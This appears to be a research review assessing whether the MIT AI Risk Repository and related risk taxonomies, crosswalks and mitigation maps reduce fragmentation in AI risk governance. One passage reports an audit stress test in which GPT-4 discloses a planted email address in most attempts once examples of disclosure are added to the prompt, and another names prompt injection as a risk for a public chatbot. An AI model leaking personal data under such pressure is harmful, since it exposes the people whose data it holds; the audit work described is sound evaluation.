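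The first version of the Repository had no heading for multi-agent risks, although the idea wasn't new. A year before the launch, Koessler and Schuett had reproduced a table by Google DeepMind researchers that listed the interaction of multiple systems as one route to catastrophe. The team later corrected this by adding a subdomain, but a safety officer who had already used the original 23 as a checklist would have found none on the subject.

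The Repository's own paper shows how easily a long list of risks can make people overconfident. Slattery and colleagues write that their "comprehensive mapping" reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, meaning areas where the risks are well understood and manageable. But the database doesn't include likelihoods or severities, so it can't identify such areas. Even a subject with a hundred entries may be one that nobody knows how to control.

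### The doubts at the launch, and the replies

Some journalists were sceptical. TechCrunch's report on the launch, *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024), asked whether the Repository would have changed any regulation if it had existed earlier, and whether agreement on the risks is enough. Boing Boing asked whether any Silicon Valley startup would consult the list before releasing its next feature.

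Nobody had evidence to answer these questions in the first weeks after the Repository's launch. TechCrunch's questions are more probing. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act five months before the launch, so the Repository came too late to influence the law's original text. Lawmakers may also have already had enough risks to consider. Governments that agree about what could go wrong can still disagree about who should pay to prevent it, and a longer list of risks doesn't help with that. Boing Boing's question is about use, which can at least be documented.

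The best reply to the numbered argument is to accept that a merged list is one more framework but deny that this matters. A library catalogue adds a volume to the library and replaces none of the books, but it helps readers find things faster. Similarly, the two auditors who meant different things by "privacy" could keep their own frameworks and still compare their findings through the Repository. A good reference could therefore reduce fragmentation even as the number of frameworks grew, but only if people consulted the same one. If every regulator and large company built its own catalogue, people would have the same trouble comparing catalogues that they now have comparing frameworks.

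The team makes this reply itself. Burges Salmon quotes it as presenting the Repository not as "a definitive source of truth" but as a common foundation and a starting point. MIT's website for the project says that no single dataset captures everything, and lists companion projects on incidents, laws, company responses and ways of reducing risk. (The last of these comes with a new taxonomy, though one of remedies.)

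The three premises don't count against a merged list offered only as a starting point, because using it doesn't require anyone to give anything up. But the team also makes larger claims in the 2026 paper, calling the Repository "critical infrastructure" for governing AI and a foundation for the objective standards that audits need. An auditing standard works only if auditors, their clients and regulators put its categories ahead of their own, at least when they report results. The second premise is a serious obstacle to that, since a company whose categories are commitments, or a regulator whose categories are law, has good reason to refuse.

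## The case that lists help only when tied to tests, controls and authority

One can accept that a merged list helps people share terms and also adds one more framework, yet think neither effect matters much because naming a risk is the easy part. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that the hard part of an audit is what they call operationalization, turning a named risk into a test, a measured result and a judgement of severity. They write that a taxonomy nobody can use in this way is only a glossary.

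The hospital needs more than a good test. Suppose staff discover that the triage tool reveals one patient's details to another. They then need a control, which is a measure that reduces the risk, such as stripping out names before the text reaches the model. They also need someone with the power to order that control or refuse the purchase. On this view, naming a risk is necessary but does little until it leads to a measurement, a control and somebody able to act. No single paper defends the whole view. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue for measurement, and the evidence on controls and authority comes from other sources.

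### From a named risk to a grade

Their worked example is the leak of personal data, the risk they match to seven outside frameworks, so an auditor who tests for it once can cite the result under all seven. They list its mechanisms, the concrete ways in which a leak can happen:

- Disclosure: somebody enters personal data while using the model, and the model later reveals it to another person.
- Memorization: the model repeats personal data that it absorbed in training.
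- Cross-customer contamination: one customer's data reaches another customer.

Eticas, their firm, has designed tests for disclosure and memorization. The entry still lists contamination, with an empty slot for its test, so a reader can see that nobody tested for it. An ordinary checklist would show a tick next to "privacy" whether or not anyone had tested for contamination.

The example follows disclosure. The tester puts an email address into the text given to the model, then counts how often the model reveals it. There are three versions of the test, and each puts more pressure on the model. The results are for GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023:

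| What the tester adds to the request | Disclosure rate | Severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1 |
| One example of the model revealing personal data | 51% | 4 |
| Three such examples | 84% | 5 |

The worst severity sets the grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade on an A-to-E scale. The auditor also labels the problem "systemic" because two of the three results have a severity of 3 or more. Averaging the rates would give 45% and hide the most useful finding, that the model refuses a plain request but complies about half the time after a single example.

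The severity thresholds depend on the mechanism. Disclosure reaches severity 5 at a rate of 60%, while memorization reaches it at 30%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reason that a user who typed in the data has some idea that it is exposed, while a person whose data was in the training set has none. That reasoning works when people enter their own details. In a hospital, however, a nurse enters the patient's data, so the more lenient 60% threshold looks wrong. The paper allows for a higher severity after even one leak in regulated settings, but someone at the hospital would have to know to ask for it.

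The example is weak evidence. Its rates were already published for DecodingTrust, a 2023 public benchmark, and come from an old model, so a buyer can't use the E to judge models on sale today. The authors call their thresholds a first-pass calibration, and they have run the whole procedure on parts of only two of their five core areas, privacy and bias. Eticas also sells audits, and it keeps most of its test designs and thresholds private, so outsiders can't easily check whether the method works as well for other risks.

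Letting the worst result set the grade also makes the grade depend on how hard the auditor tries. An auditor who made only the plain request would have recorded a severity of 1 for the same model that got an E. Two auditors can therefore use the same risk name, mechanism and thresholds and still reach opposite conclusions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that audits with different tests would remain comparable "at the conceptual level", but that only means that both auditors looked at the same risk. A regulator who wants to compare grades needs auditors to run the same tests.

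The example ends with the grade. In ISO's terms, the auditor has analysed the risk, but nobody has compared the result with the hospital's own criteria or chosen a response. The paper doesn't propose a control for this leak or identify who would have to act on an E.

### Choosing the risks that apply

A full audit by Eticas usually covers ten to thirty of the 70 subcategories in its taxonomy, so somebody has to choose them based on how people will use the system. Even the E for disclosure matters less if only trusted staff can write to the model, because an attacker could not add the examples that broke its refusals.

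Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM address this earlier step in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025). A foundation model is a general model that companies adapt to many tasks. It may make things up equally often in two products, but this matters far more in a summary of a contract than in a summary of a film review.

The team took five risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas and asked five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, when each risk would be worth considering. The researchers came up with 14 conditions, which the team turned into questions and divided among three questionnaires: one for when an organization defines the use, one for when it acquires a model, and one for when it builds the product.

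Their example is a chatbot that answers tourists' questions at a visitor centre. The project owner fills in the first questionnaire and reports that members of the public will type into the chatbot, can see its replies and might be malicious. Those answers point to a risk of prompt injection, in which a user words the input to manipulate the model's behaviour. After the company picks a model, a data scientist checks its documentation to see whether the developer screened the training data for toxic content. If the documentation doesn't mention screening and no benchmark results are available, the authors would flag toxic output too, since there is no evidence against it. Somebody then checks that the model's licence permits this use.

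Each question goes to a person who can answer it, at a time when the answer exists, which is an advantage over a checklist. But the questionnaires yield only what the authors call "potential" risks. Other people still have to decide which are relevant, and setting priorities is outside the paper's scope. The work also grows quickly. Five risks needed nearly three conditions each. At that rate, the Repository's 24 subdomains would need about 67 conditions, and probably more, since most subdomains are broader than a single risk.

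Software could take over some of this. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that combines a description of an AI use with one of the Repository's 24 subdomains to form a claim, such as that unfair discrimination is a risk in voice controls for cars. It splits the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for evidence on each, and marks the risk as relevant if the evidence supports more than half of them.

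The team tested the program on 200 cases based on real incidents in which the risk had caused trouble, and on 120 pairs of uses and risks that ChatGPT had written to be unrelated. They compared it with an ordinary language model and worded each claim in two ways.

| Wording of the claim | System | Real risks missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is a risk" | LITMUS | 4 | 33 |
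| "is a risk" | Language model | 1 | 32 |
| "is not a risk" | LITMUS | 23 | 11 |
| "is not a risk" | Language model | 0 | 55 |

Tirupathi and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that their program, unlike the language model, isn't sensitive to wording. When the wording changed, the program's missed risks rose nearly sixfold, and its overall score stayed at 0.91 only because false alarms fell. A hospital would rather read through 33 false alarms than miss 23 real dangers. A better argument for the program is that it shows its sources, for and against, whereas the language model often invented them.

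One of its mistakes involved a model that forecasts house prices. In the real incident, the property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after its forecasts proved inaccurate. But the program found papers about very accurate forecasting models and ruled out poor capability as a risk. It also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk, so it would tend to discard new dangers that nobody has written about, which a broad list is partly meant to bring to people's attention.

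Tirupathi and colleagues leave the final judgement to people, because two well-informed experts can reasonably disagree about whether a risk applies. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, tried to show how much the answer depends on who is asked by having a language model assess three systems from the positions of eight or nine groups each, such as surgeons, nurses and patients. The simulated groups disagreed on 21% of the risks for a medical diagnosis assistant, 56% for a self-driving car and 66% for a fraud detector. No actual surgeons or patients took part, and a single dissenting group counted as a disagreement, so these percentages don't show how often real people disagree. Someone with authority still has to settle real disagreements of this kind, because a questionnaire or search program can't.

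### The datasets that MIT linked to its list

The Repository's team also uses the domain taxonomy to organize several companion projects, so that someone who starts with a risk can look up what has gone wrong and what the law requires.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* uses a language model to sort 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. The Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* does the same with more than 1,000 law and policy documents from an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Unmitigated?* (2026) classifies companies' public statements under the same 24 subdomains.

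The team has not finished systematically validating the classifications in either the incident or the governance dataset. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an early check of the governance work that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that security attacks and governance failure are among the risks covered by the most documents, while AI welfare and multi-agent risks are among the least covered. It also warns that most of the documents are American, that many are only proposals, and that the language model gives too much credit to documents that use the language of governance. That last bias may partly explain why governance failure ranks high.

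On the view that naming risks does little by itself, controls are the most important addition to a list. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations, or actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful, from 13 well-known documents. It sorts them into four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability) with 23 subcategories. The documents came from a quick scan, not a systematic search, and most are about companies that build or deploy the most capable models, so a hospital that buys AI will find less in them that applies to it.

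All 13 documents recommend "risk management", and 125 of the mitigations fall under it, but they don't agree on what it means. The heading covers reviews of a developer's safety framework, a specific technique for analysing hazards, and changes to how an organization vets its AI suppliers. In an earlier survey that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% of experts answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the project's first account of this work, warns that organizations could do almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk and claim to be practising risk management. The jingle fallacy therefore applies to mitigations too, since two companies can both report that they manage privacy risks when their practices have almost nothing in common.

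Many of the mitigations don't specify a risk, which makes it hard to choose among them. Yet Saeri and colleagues classify seven of the 13 source documents as explicitly matching mitigations to risks, and these seven supplied 539 of the 831 entries. When the team copied the entries, it recorded an identifier, a name and a description, with no separate field for the risk. So in this case merging lost some of the information that someone deciding what to do would most want.

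Even an explicit link between a risk and a control may not help much. One of the 13 documents pairs the risk that an AI system will pursue its own goals with the control "implement AI alignment validation system", but AI alignment is an unsolved research problem. The review also didn't cover how well each mitigation works or what it costs. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, adds that the taxonomy doesn't record how mature a mitigation is, and finds that a safeguard's existence is weak evidence that it protects anyone. MIT acknowledges these gaps in a guide for AI assistants that answer questions from its data, which asks the assistants to keep mitigations separate from evidence that the mitigations work.

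### Whether the links bring a decision closer

*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that brings these datasets together. A user picks one of the 24 subdomains and gets a page with its definition and the matching risks, incidents and laws. The paper calls this "co-location rather than synthesis", since users must work out the connections themselves. As of April 2026, nine months after the team had called for a systematic map from risks to mitigations, the project was still exploring one.

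The hospital's safety officer might open the page for "lack of capability or robustness" because she worries that the triage tool will rank a heart attack as routine. A report of a similar tool failing elsewhere could help by suggesting a test to demand from the vendor. A law could help if it is in force and applies to hospitals, and the governance dataset lets her filter out proposals. The mitigation heading "testing and auditing" would add little, since she already knew to test the tool. None of these pages could give her the number of missed heart attacks her hospital will tolerate, or the authority to stop the purchase.

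A link to another list can bring a decision closer if that list contains something the next step needs. Otherwise it mostly adds more to read. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) illustrate both outcomes in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They applied MIT's mitigation taxonomy to news reports of AI incidents and found that many of the responses did not fit it. They added four categories: corrective actions and restrictions, legal enforcement, financial measures, and denial. The result was another taxonomy, with 32 subcategories. They did not check whether anyone carried out the reported responses or whether the responses worked.

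The types added to the original taxonomy made up between 37% and 42% of all labelled responses, and many of these require somebody with power over the company or the product, such as a court or a regulator. News reports probably exaggerate the share, because a lawsuit is more likely to be reported than a quiet software fix. Even so, a hospital that relied on the original taxonomy could overlook some of the people who might force a change.

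*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. Only 2% of the 609 pairings, or about 12, scored a 3, almost all of them in two EU laws. No voluntary framework or company policy scored a 3. One person assigned the scores using their own taxonomy, and a 3 doesn't mean that the provision works. But the scores distinguish a declaration that mentions a risk from a law that can punish somebody for it, which a simple count of documents would not do.

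Other evidence suggests that authority is often missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before releasing a model. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) traced many of 202 privacy and ethical incidents to poor organizational decisions and failures to comply with the law, and found that few corrective measures followed. In the experience of Galdon Clavell and colleagues, AI systems often discriminate because no process required anyone to check for it before deployment. None of these sources compares organizations that gave somebody the power to act with similar ones that didn't, so they can't show how much harm that power prevents.

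The weakest part of this view is that it requires a measurement. A hospital can forbid staff to enter patients' names into a chatbot without knowing how often the chatbot leaks them. It needs only a named risk, an obvious control and a manager who can issue the rule. Measurement matters more when the control is expensive, or when the manager wants to know whether it worked.

Requiring tests could also exclude risks that are hard to measure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat copyright as something a system audit cannot measure, and Piorkowski and colleagues leave out effects on jobs, communities and the environment because these may not be traceable to any part of the system. Both choices are sensible for the tools they were building, but an organization that managed only the risks such tools cover would stop looking at the others. A broad list would at least remind it that those risks exist.

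## Has merging reduced fragmentation?

Fragmentation can fall if the number of frameworks shrinks, if researchers match more of them to a common reference, or if people start using the same terms. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a regulator could compare a hundred hospitals' different forms if each form listed the nearest Repository subdomain beside its own headings. Since the Repository's launch in August 2024, the number of frameworks has grown and matching has improved, but there is little sign yet of shared terms outside research papers.

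### The number of frameworks

The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown with each of its four versions:

| Version | Documents | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| December 2025 (described in the March 2026 paper) | 74 | 1,725 |

The number of documents rose by 72% in sixteen months, and the number of entries more than doubled. The number of entries says little about fragmentation, since it depends on how people count. Rao and colleagues, for example, report 967 entries for a version with the original 43 documents. The number of documents is a better guide, but a document can be new to the Repository without being new. The list in the paper by Slattery and colleagues gives each one's year of publication:

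| Year of publication | In the first version | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 20 | 6 |
| 2024 | 9 | 12 |
| 2025 | 0 | 11 |

Of the 31 later additions, 8 came out in 2023 or earlier. At least four of the 2024 additions also predate the launch, including AIR 2024 and NIST's list of generative AI risks. So at least 12 of the 31 are older works that the team found late. The first update, described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), added 13 documents, and at least 10 of them had appeared before the launch, one in 2018. The team did not add the UK government's discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit until December 2025.

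At least 11 of the additions are newer than the Repository, including a Chinese government framework from September 2024. The dates of the other eight are unclear, because either the list gives only the year 2024 or the paper and the project's website give different years.

The fall in yearly totals, from 26 documents in 2023 to 21 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, is weak evidence that merging has reduced fragmentation. The team searched the academic databases only once, in April 2024, and has relied on recommendations since. Recent papers have had less time to be recommended. The first version missed 6 of the 26 documents from 2023, so the total for 2025 will probably rise too.

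The recommendations are also hard to interpret. Between May 2024 and March 2025, people suggested 44 documents, and the team accepted half of them. In the next nine months, people suggested 78, and the team accepted nine. Perhaps fewer people were writing broad frameworks by then. Or people may have been writing just as many taxonomies, but on narrower subjects that the team's rules exclude, in which case the Repository would leave out much of the growth. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the 2024 search every year with the same rules, and count the narrow taxonomies too.

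Even a reliable fall in the yearly count wouldn't show that the Repository caused it. The surge in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, and interest in writing taxonomies might have faded anyway.

### What people have published since the launch

Some researchers have used the Repository's categories instead of writing new ones. Rao and colleagues studied which risks developers report, because earlier collections had relied on researchers and news stories. They went through nearly 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. About 64,000 had a section on risks, but 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The rest yielded 2,863 distinct risks, more than the Repository has. This gave the field another list of risks, but the team sorted them under the Repository's existing categories.

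*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses the Repository outside the study of taxonomies. Its author used software to group 7,787 news articles into 14 recurring topics. To label each topic, a program compared its wording with the Repository's definitions and assigned the most similar subdomains. The paper calls the Repository an "external source of risk labels", which is close to what the Repository's team hoped it would become.

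Other researchers have written new taxonomies while citing the Repository. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) classifies risks that arise when companies give AI agents accounts and credentials. It draws on the Repository but justifies a separate taxonomy on the grounds that the Repository "does not address identity governance as a primary risk domain". Slattery and colleagues wanted their review to help people find neglected subjects, and this paper used it that way, but in doing so it added another taxonomy.

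*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), a workplace taxonomy from August 2026, fits the case for merging less well. The team knew the Repository well, since it included Daniele Quercia, who had co-written the model-card study. The paper gives three reasons for a new scheme. Existing categories are too broad to apply to a particular job. Most taxonomies of AI agents treat the agents as purely technical systems and leave out the people who work with them. Taxonomies built from incident reports also miss slow harms, such as workers losing a skill they no longer practice.

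The team had a language model write 8,356 short risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks, and added 233 real incidents and failures. They tried to sort these under a 2025 taxonomy of generative AI risks by Li and colleagues, and created new categories for those that didn't fit, ending up with 15 categories and 44 subcategories. Li's taxonomy is one of the Repository's 74 source documents, so the team built on a source instead of the merged version.

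They then asked 26 workers to classify five scenarios each, using the new taxonomy, Li's and the Repository's. With the Repository's seven domains, the workers put 52% of their answers under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". A family doctor complained that the Repository's categories emphasized the technical failure rather than the danger to the patient.

These results call for some caution because the researchers tested their own taxonomy on the kind of scenarios they had built it for. It scored only slightly higher than Li's for ease of use (5.75 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale). They also left the Repository out of the direct comparison because so many answers fell under one heading. That concentration is a problem for a common vocabulary. If two companies both report trouble with their workplace agents under "system failures", a regulator can't tell whether they have the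 same trouble. The 24 subdomains would separate some of these cases, but the paper doesn't report how the workers' answers divided among them.

All of these works cite the Repository, so they can't show how many new taxonomies don't. They do show that a new publication need not add to the confusion. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) presents a taxonomy built from Reddit discussions, with a table that marks each of the Repository's subdomains as covered, partly covered or not covered. A reader can quickly see that the taxonomy leaves out AI welfare. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that the field needs several frameworks rather than one, because an auditor and a software developer need to arrange risks differently. If they are right, the number of frameworks matters less than how well people can translate between them.

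### The arithmetic of crosswalks

The best argument for a common reference is that it saves a great deal of translation. Without one, anybody who wanted to compare all 74 documents would need a crosswalk for every pair. Each document has 73 possible partners, and multiplying 74 by 73 counts every pair twice, so the total is:

74 × 73 / 2 = 2,701 crosswalks

With a common reference, the 74 documents need only 74 crosswalks, one from each document to the reference. The saving grows as people publish more. A 75th document would need 74 new crosswalks under the pairwise method, but only one to the reference.

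Competing references reduce the saving, but not by much. Three rivals, each matched to all 74 documents and to one another, would need:

(3 × 74) + 3 = 225 crosswalks

That is about a twelfth of 2,701. This weakens the sceptics' worry that people would end up comparing catalogues instead of frameworks, at least as far as the amount of work goes. Some catalogues already link to others. IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, one of the rival catalogues, records its crosswalks in a standard format that other software can read, according to Bagehorn and colleagues. The Eticas taxonomy links to 18 frameworks, including the Repository and IBM's Atlas, and is available in IBM's software.

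The Repository has in effect produced its share of the crosswalks by sorting entries from 72 of the 74 documents (the other two had no distinct risk categories). A safety officer can now filter a spreadsheet to find entries on overreliance from dozens of frameworks, which is the clearest reduction in fragmentation since 2024.

### What gets lost in matching

The Repository records which subdomain fits an entry best, but not how well it fits. The Eticas crosswalks do grade each match, with labels from SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies:

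- An exact match means that people can use the two categories interchangeably.
- A close match means that they can do so for some purposes.
- A broad or narrow match means that one category contains the other. For example, the Eticas category for leaks of personal data has a narrow match to an article of the EU's AI Act that deals only with deliberate attacks on confidentiality.

If category A exactly matches B, and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. Close matches can't be safely chained this way, because the small differences add up. Suppose three categories each cover 100 incidents, and each shares 80 with the next. The first and third might share only 60. With a fourth category on the same terms, the first and last might share only 40.

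The 74 crosswalks to the Repository replace 2,701 direct ones, but they make every comparison between two documents indirect. To compare a NIST category with an IBM one, a user has to match the NIST category to one in the Repository, and then match that one to IBM's.

Chaining links between frameworks can equate things that are different, as one Eticas entry shows. The entry covers systems that produce worse outcomes for protected groups, and has ten links to eight frameworks, nine labelled close and one broad. One of the close links goes to the Repository's "unequal performance across groups". Another goes to a control in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, under which organizations assess the impact of their systems. Either link is reasonable alone, but chaining them would treat a harm as equivalent to a procedure. A hospital that had completed an impact assessment could then appear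 to have dealt with a triage tool that works poorly for patients who speak little English. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoided the label "exact" because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing.

Some matches look doubtful even without a chain. The same entry has a close link to the AI Act's ban on social scoring, although the paper elsewhere calls the ban "distinct and narrower" than the Act's general rule on bias. *Move Fast and Mend Things* counts the Repository's "competitive dynamics" as partly covered by its own category for vendor hype. The Repository's heading is about developers who release unsafe systems because they are racing one another, but a company can exaggerate what its product does without being in such a race.

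Researchers also disagree about what the Repository contains. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list no match in it for their category on AI agents. But that category includes failures among several agents, and the Repository has had a subdomain for multi-agent risks since April 2025. La Malfa and colleagues overstate the Repository's focus on agents, describing it as one of two classifications "built specifically for agentic systems". A regulator would underestimate the Repository's coverage of agents by relying on the first paper and overestimate it by relying on the second.

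Merging is difficult partly because frameworks divide up the subject in different ways. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found four ways among the 18 frameworks they reviewed: by what can go wrong, by stage of development, by where a risk originates, and by ethical principle. They matched the Chinese government's framework only at the level of whole categories because it sorts risks by origin. More effort wouldn't produce a finer match, because a category such as "risks from training data" includes privacy, bias and security risks, so it has no single equivalent in a list of harms.

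The number of matches has grown, but nobody has measured how good they are. A simple check would be to have two teams match and grade the same frameworks separately, then compare results.

### Whether people use the same terms

In a 2022 joint roadmap, which Slattery and colleagues quote, the United States and the European Union said that "shared terminologies and taxonomies are essential" for managing AI risk across borders. But the Repository's risk categories do not yet appear to have replaced those in any law or binding standard. The EU's AI Act could not have used them because it predates the Repository.

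Common terms would be more likely to appear in the technical standards that support the Act, which companies will be able to follow to show that they comply with the law. But Golpayegani and colleagues report that the full set is still unpublished past its deadline, and warn that the standards may define terms slightly differently from the Act. If so, companies will have to work with two vocabularies within a single legal system.

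Golpayegani and colleagues have tried to build a shared vocabulary from terms in the AI Act and in ISO's standards on AI and risk. They produced two linked vocabularies that software can process. AIRO describes how an AI system, its purpose, its users, its risks and its safeguards relate to one another, and VAIR lists terms for each. The group behind the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a set of standard terms for data-protection records, then agreed to widen its scope to AI and accepted much of this work. By contrast, the Repository is a spreadsheet. Software can open it, but the file doesn't encode how the terms relate to one another or to the law.

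Golpayegani and colleagues also counted who had used their vocabularies, which nobody seems to have done for the Repository. They read 121 works that cited the original papers, excluding those by the lead author:

| | AIRO | VAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Works that cite it | 63 | 58 |
| Discuss it as related work | 36 | 23 |
| Reuse the vocabulary | 22 | 8 |
| Reuse the authors' legal analysis | 3 | 14 |

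About a third of the works that cited AIRO used it, among them IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus. Only two works, one of them the Eticas taxonomy, took terms from the Data Privacy Vocabulary, so approval by an established group has not yet led to much use. People drew most on VAIR's legal analysis, especially its five criteria for deciding whether the Act treats a system as high-risk: the field in which people use it, its purpose, what it can do, who operates it and whom it affects. This is some evidence, though mostly from researchers citing other researchers, that people adopt shared terms more readily when the terms help them answer a question the law requires them to ask.

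Consistent terms are easier to achieve within one organization than across several. The website that Michaels and colleagues describe uses the same headings throughout, but this shows only that MIT uses its own terms consistently.

The same term can also refer to different practices, as "risk management" does. Saeri and colleagues found this problem with "red teaming", which generally means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Documents differ on who should do it, what they should do and how it reduces risk. A survey based only on shared terms would count this as agreement.

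A better survey would compare the definitions as well as the headings in laws, standards and company safety policies from before and after August 2024. For each category, it would record whether the writers borrowed it from the Repository or another common source, or wrote it themselves. It would also need to include documents that never mention the Repository, since those are the most likely to show no change.

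## Who uses the merged lists, and for what?

The people who built the Repository have published the fullest account of who uses it. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, their work has more than 360 citations and their website has had 370,000 users. They have given more than 50 presentations and other briefings, including talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The page also prints testimonials from six people, including a vice president at the defense contractor Leidos, a lawyer at Oracle and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

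Many people know about the Repository, which is the first of the five levels of effect, but the figures provide much less evidence about the other four.

### What citations and traffic show

The traffic figures cover the Initiative's whole website, which also has the incident tracker and the map of AI laws. The Initiative says its site ranks near the top of search results for queries about AI risks and incidents, so some visitors were probably looking for news of accidents. The 370,000 users account for about 800,000 page views, or roughly two each. Few page views don't necessarily mean little use, because the Repository is a spreadsheet that people can copy. A safety officer could copy it on her first visit and work from it for a year without coming back, but her page view would count the same as one from someone who closed the page after ten seconds.

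Citations vary just as much in how they use the Repository, though each adds one to the total. Zhang's master's project, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), mentions the Repository in one sentence as a prominent example of a risk taxonomy. It then builds a different taxonomy, which sorts possible attackers by attributes such as money and technical skill. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, has a paragraph on the Repository but misstates its seven domains, listing "economic impact" and "societal well-being" as separate domains and including none for malicious actors. Rao and colleagues apply the actual domains to their model cards.

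Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 360 citations involve reuse. Golpayegani and colleagues found reuse rates of 14% and 35% for their two vocabularies. At those rates, between 50 and 126 of the 360 works would have reused something from MIT. The true number could well be lower, because authors often cite a large review just to support the claim that AI has many risks.

The testimonials are more specific, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative chose them, and a company that tried the Repository and gave up would be unlikely to appear among them. Geoffrey Schaefer of Leidos calls the Repository "a key anchor in my AI Governance work". Another user, quoted on the Initiative's home page, credits it with having "transformed our approach" to governing generative AI. This is the closest any of the testimonials comes to claiming a change in practice, but the user doesn't mention a system, a risk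 or a decision.

### Policymakers

The most prominent policy document to cite the Repository is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Governments started this series at a 2023 summit on AI safety, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel.

The report cites the Repository in at least four places. A table of ways to identify risks lists taxonomies, with the Repository and Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy as examples, and the text after it recommends taxonomies as a possible starting point. A third passage cites the Repository for the variety of AI's uses and risks, which makes it hard to test for every failure in advance. The fourth cites it for the claim that benchmark scores don't reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world, a question Slattery and colleagues did not study.

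Bengio and colleagues, though, sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with eight narrower topics beneath them, rather than using the Repository's categories. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. They knew of the Repository's 24 subdomains and deliberately wrote about fewer. That is reasonable for a report with a limited purpose, but it leaves the Repository with a minor role, and the documented effect stops at the first level.

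The citation also comes from people close to the project. Stephen Casper co-authored the Repository and was in the report's writing group, and Bengio, who chaired the report, gave one of MIT's testimonials.

In the talk at NIST, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, MIT FutureTech director Thompson offers the Initiative's help with questions such as which AI risks deserve priority. He also lists gaps that NIST might help to close, such as what should count as an AI incident. NIST hosts his slides on its website, so the agency evidently gave him a hearing, but nothing in the slides suggests that NIST has adopted the Repository's categories.

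Government officials can similarly find IBM's Atlas in two places, but neither listing obliges them to use it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Atlas's software, by Vejsbjerg and colleagues, in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The Digital Government Hub, an online library for people who work on public services, lists the Atlas paper by Bagehorn and colleagues.

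None of these documents bases a requirement on a merged list. Others might, but nobody appears to have searched laws, technical standards and procurement rules systematically. A city's purchasing form, for example, could copy the 24 subdomains without naming MIT. MIT asks AI assistants not to present its datasets as legal or safety advice.

### Auditors

Auditors are the group with the least published evidence of using the merged lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that auditors build on its taxonomies, but none of the five uses it highlights is an audit. The five are a set of company controls, a software tool, a comparison of developers' safety frameworks, a governance toolkit and a system for classifying incidents.

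The clearest case is the auditing firm Eticas, whose crosswalks let a client look up some audit results under MIT's headings. This counts as reuse, the second level, although Eticas plans its audits around its own subcategories.

Slattery and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use, building an audit around the seven domains. No published audit appears to have done this, but that is weak evidence about what auditors do, because clients often keep audit reports private. An auditor could also use the 24 subdomains to decide what to test, then mention only the tests in the report.

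She could credit the list with a third-level effect only if she recorded which test she added because of it, which would take one sentence in the report.

### Companies

Companies provide the best-documented case of reuse. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) built a list of 50 risk scenarios from the Repository, NIST's framework and IBM's Atlas. All three work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. Some scenarios keep the Repository's wording, such as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" (the full name of an MIT subdomain) and "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality".

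The team then worked out what a company could do about each scenario. They started with more than 100 controls and merged overlapping ones, leaving about 40. A control covers four scenarios on average, and one of the broadest, a program of adversarial testing, covers eight. Good documentation helps both with opaque systems and with users who trust a system too much or too little. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI law also require documentation, so a company can do the work once and record it under several headings. Critics who think bare lists achieve little ask for this kind of link between a risk and an action.

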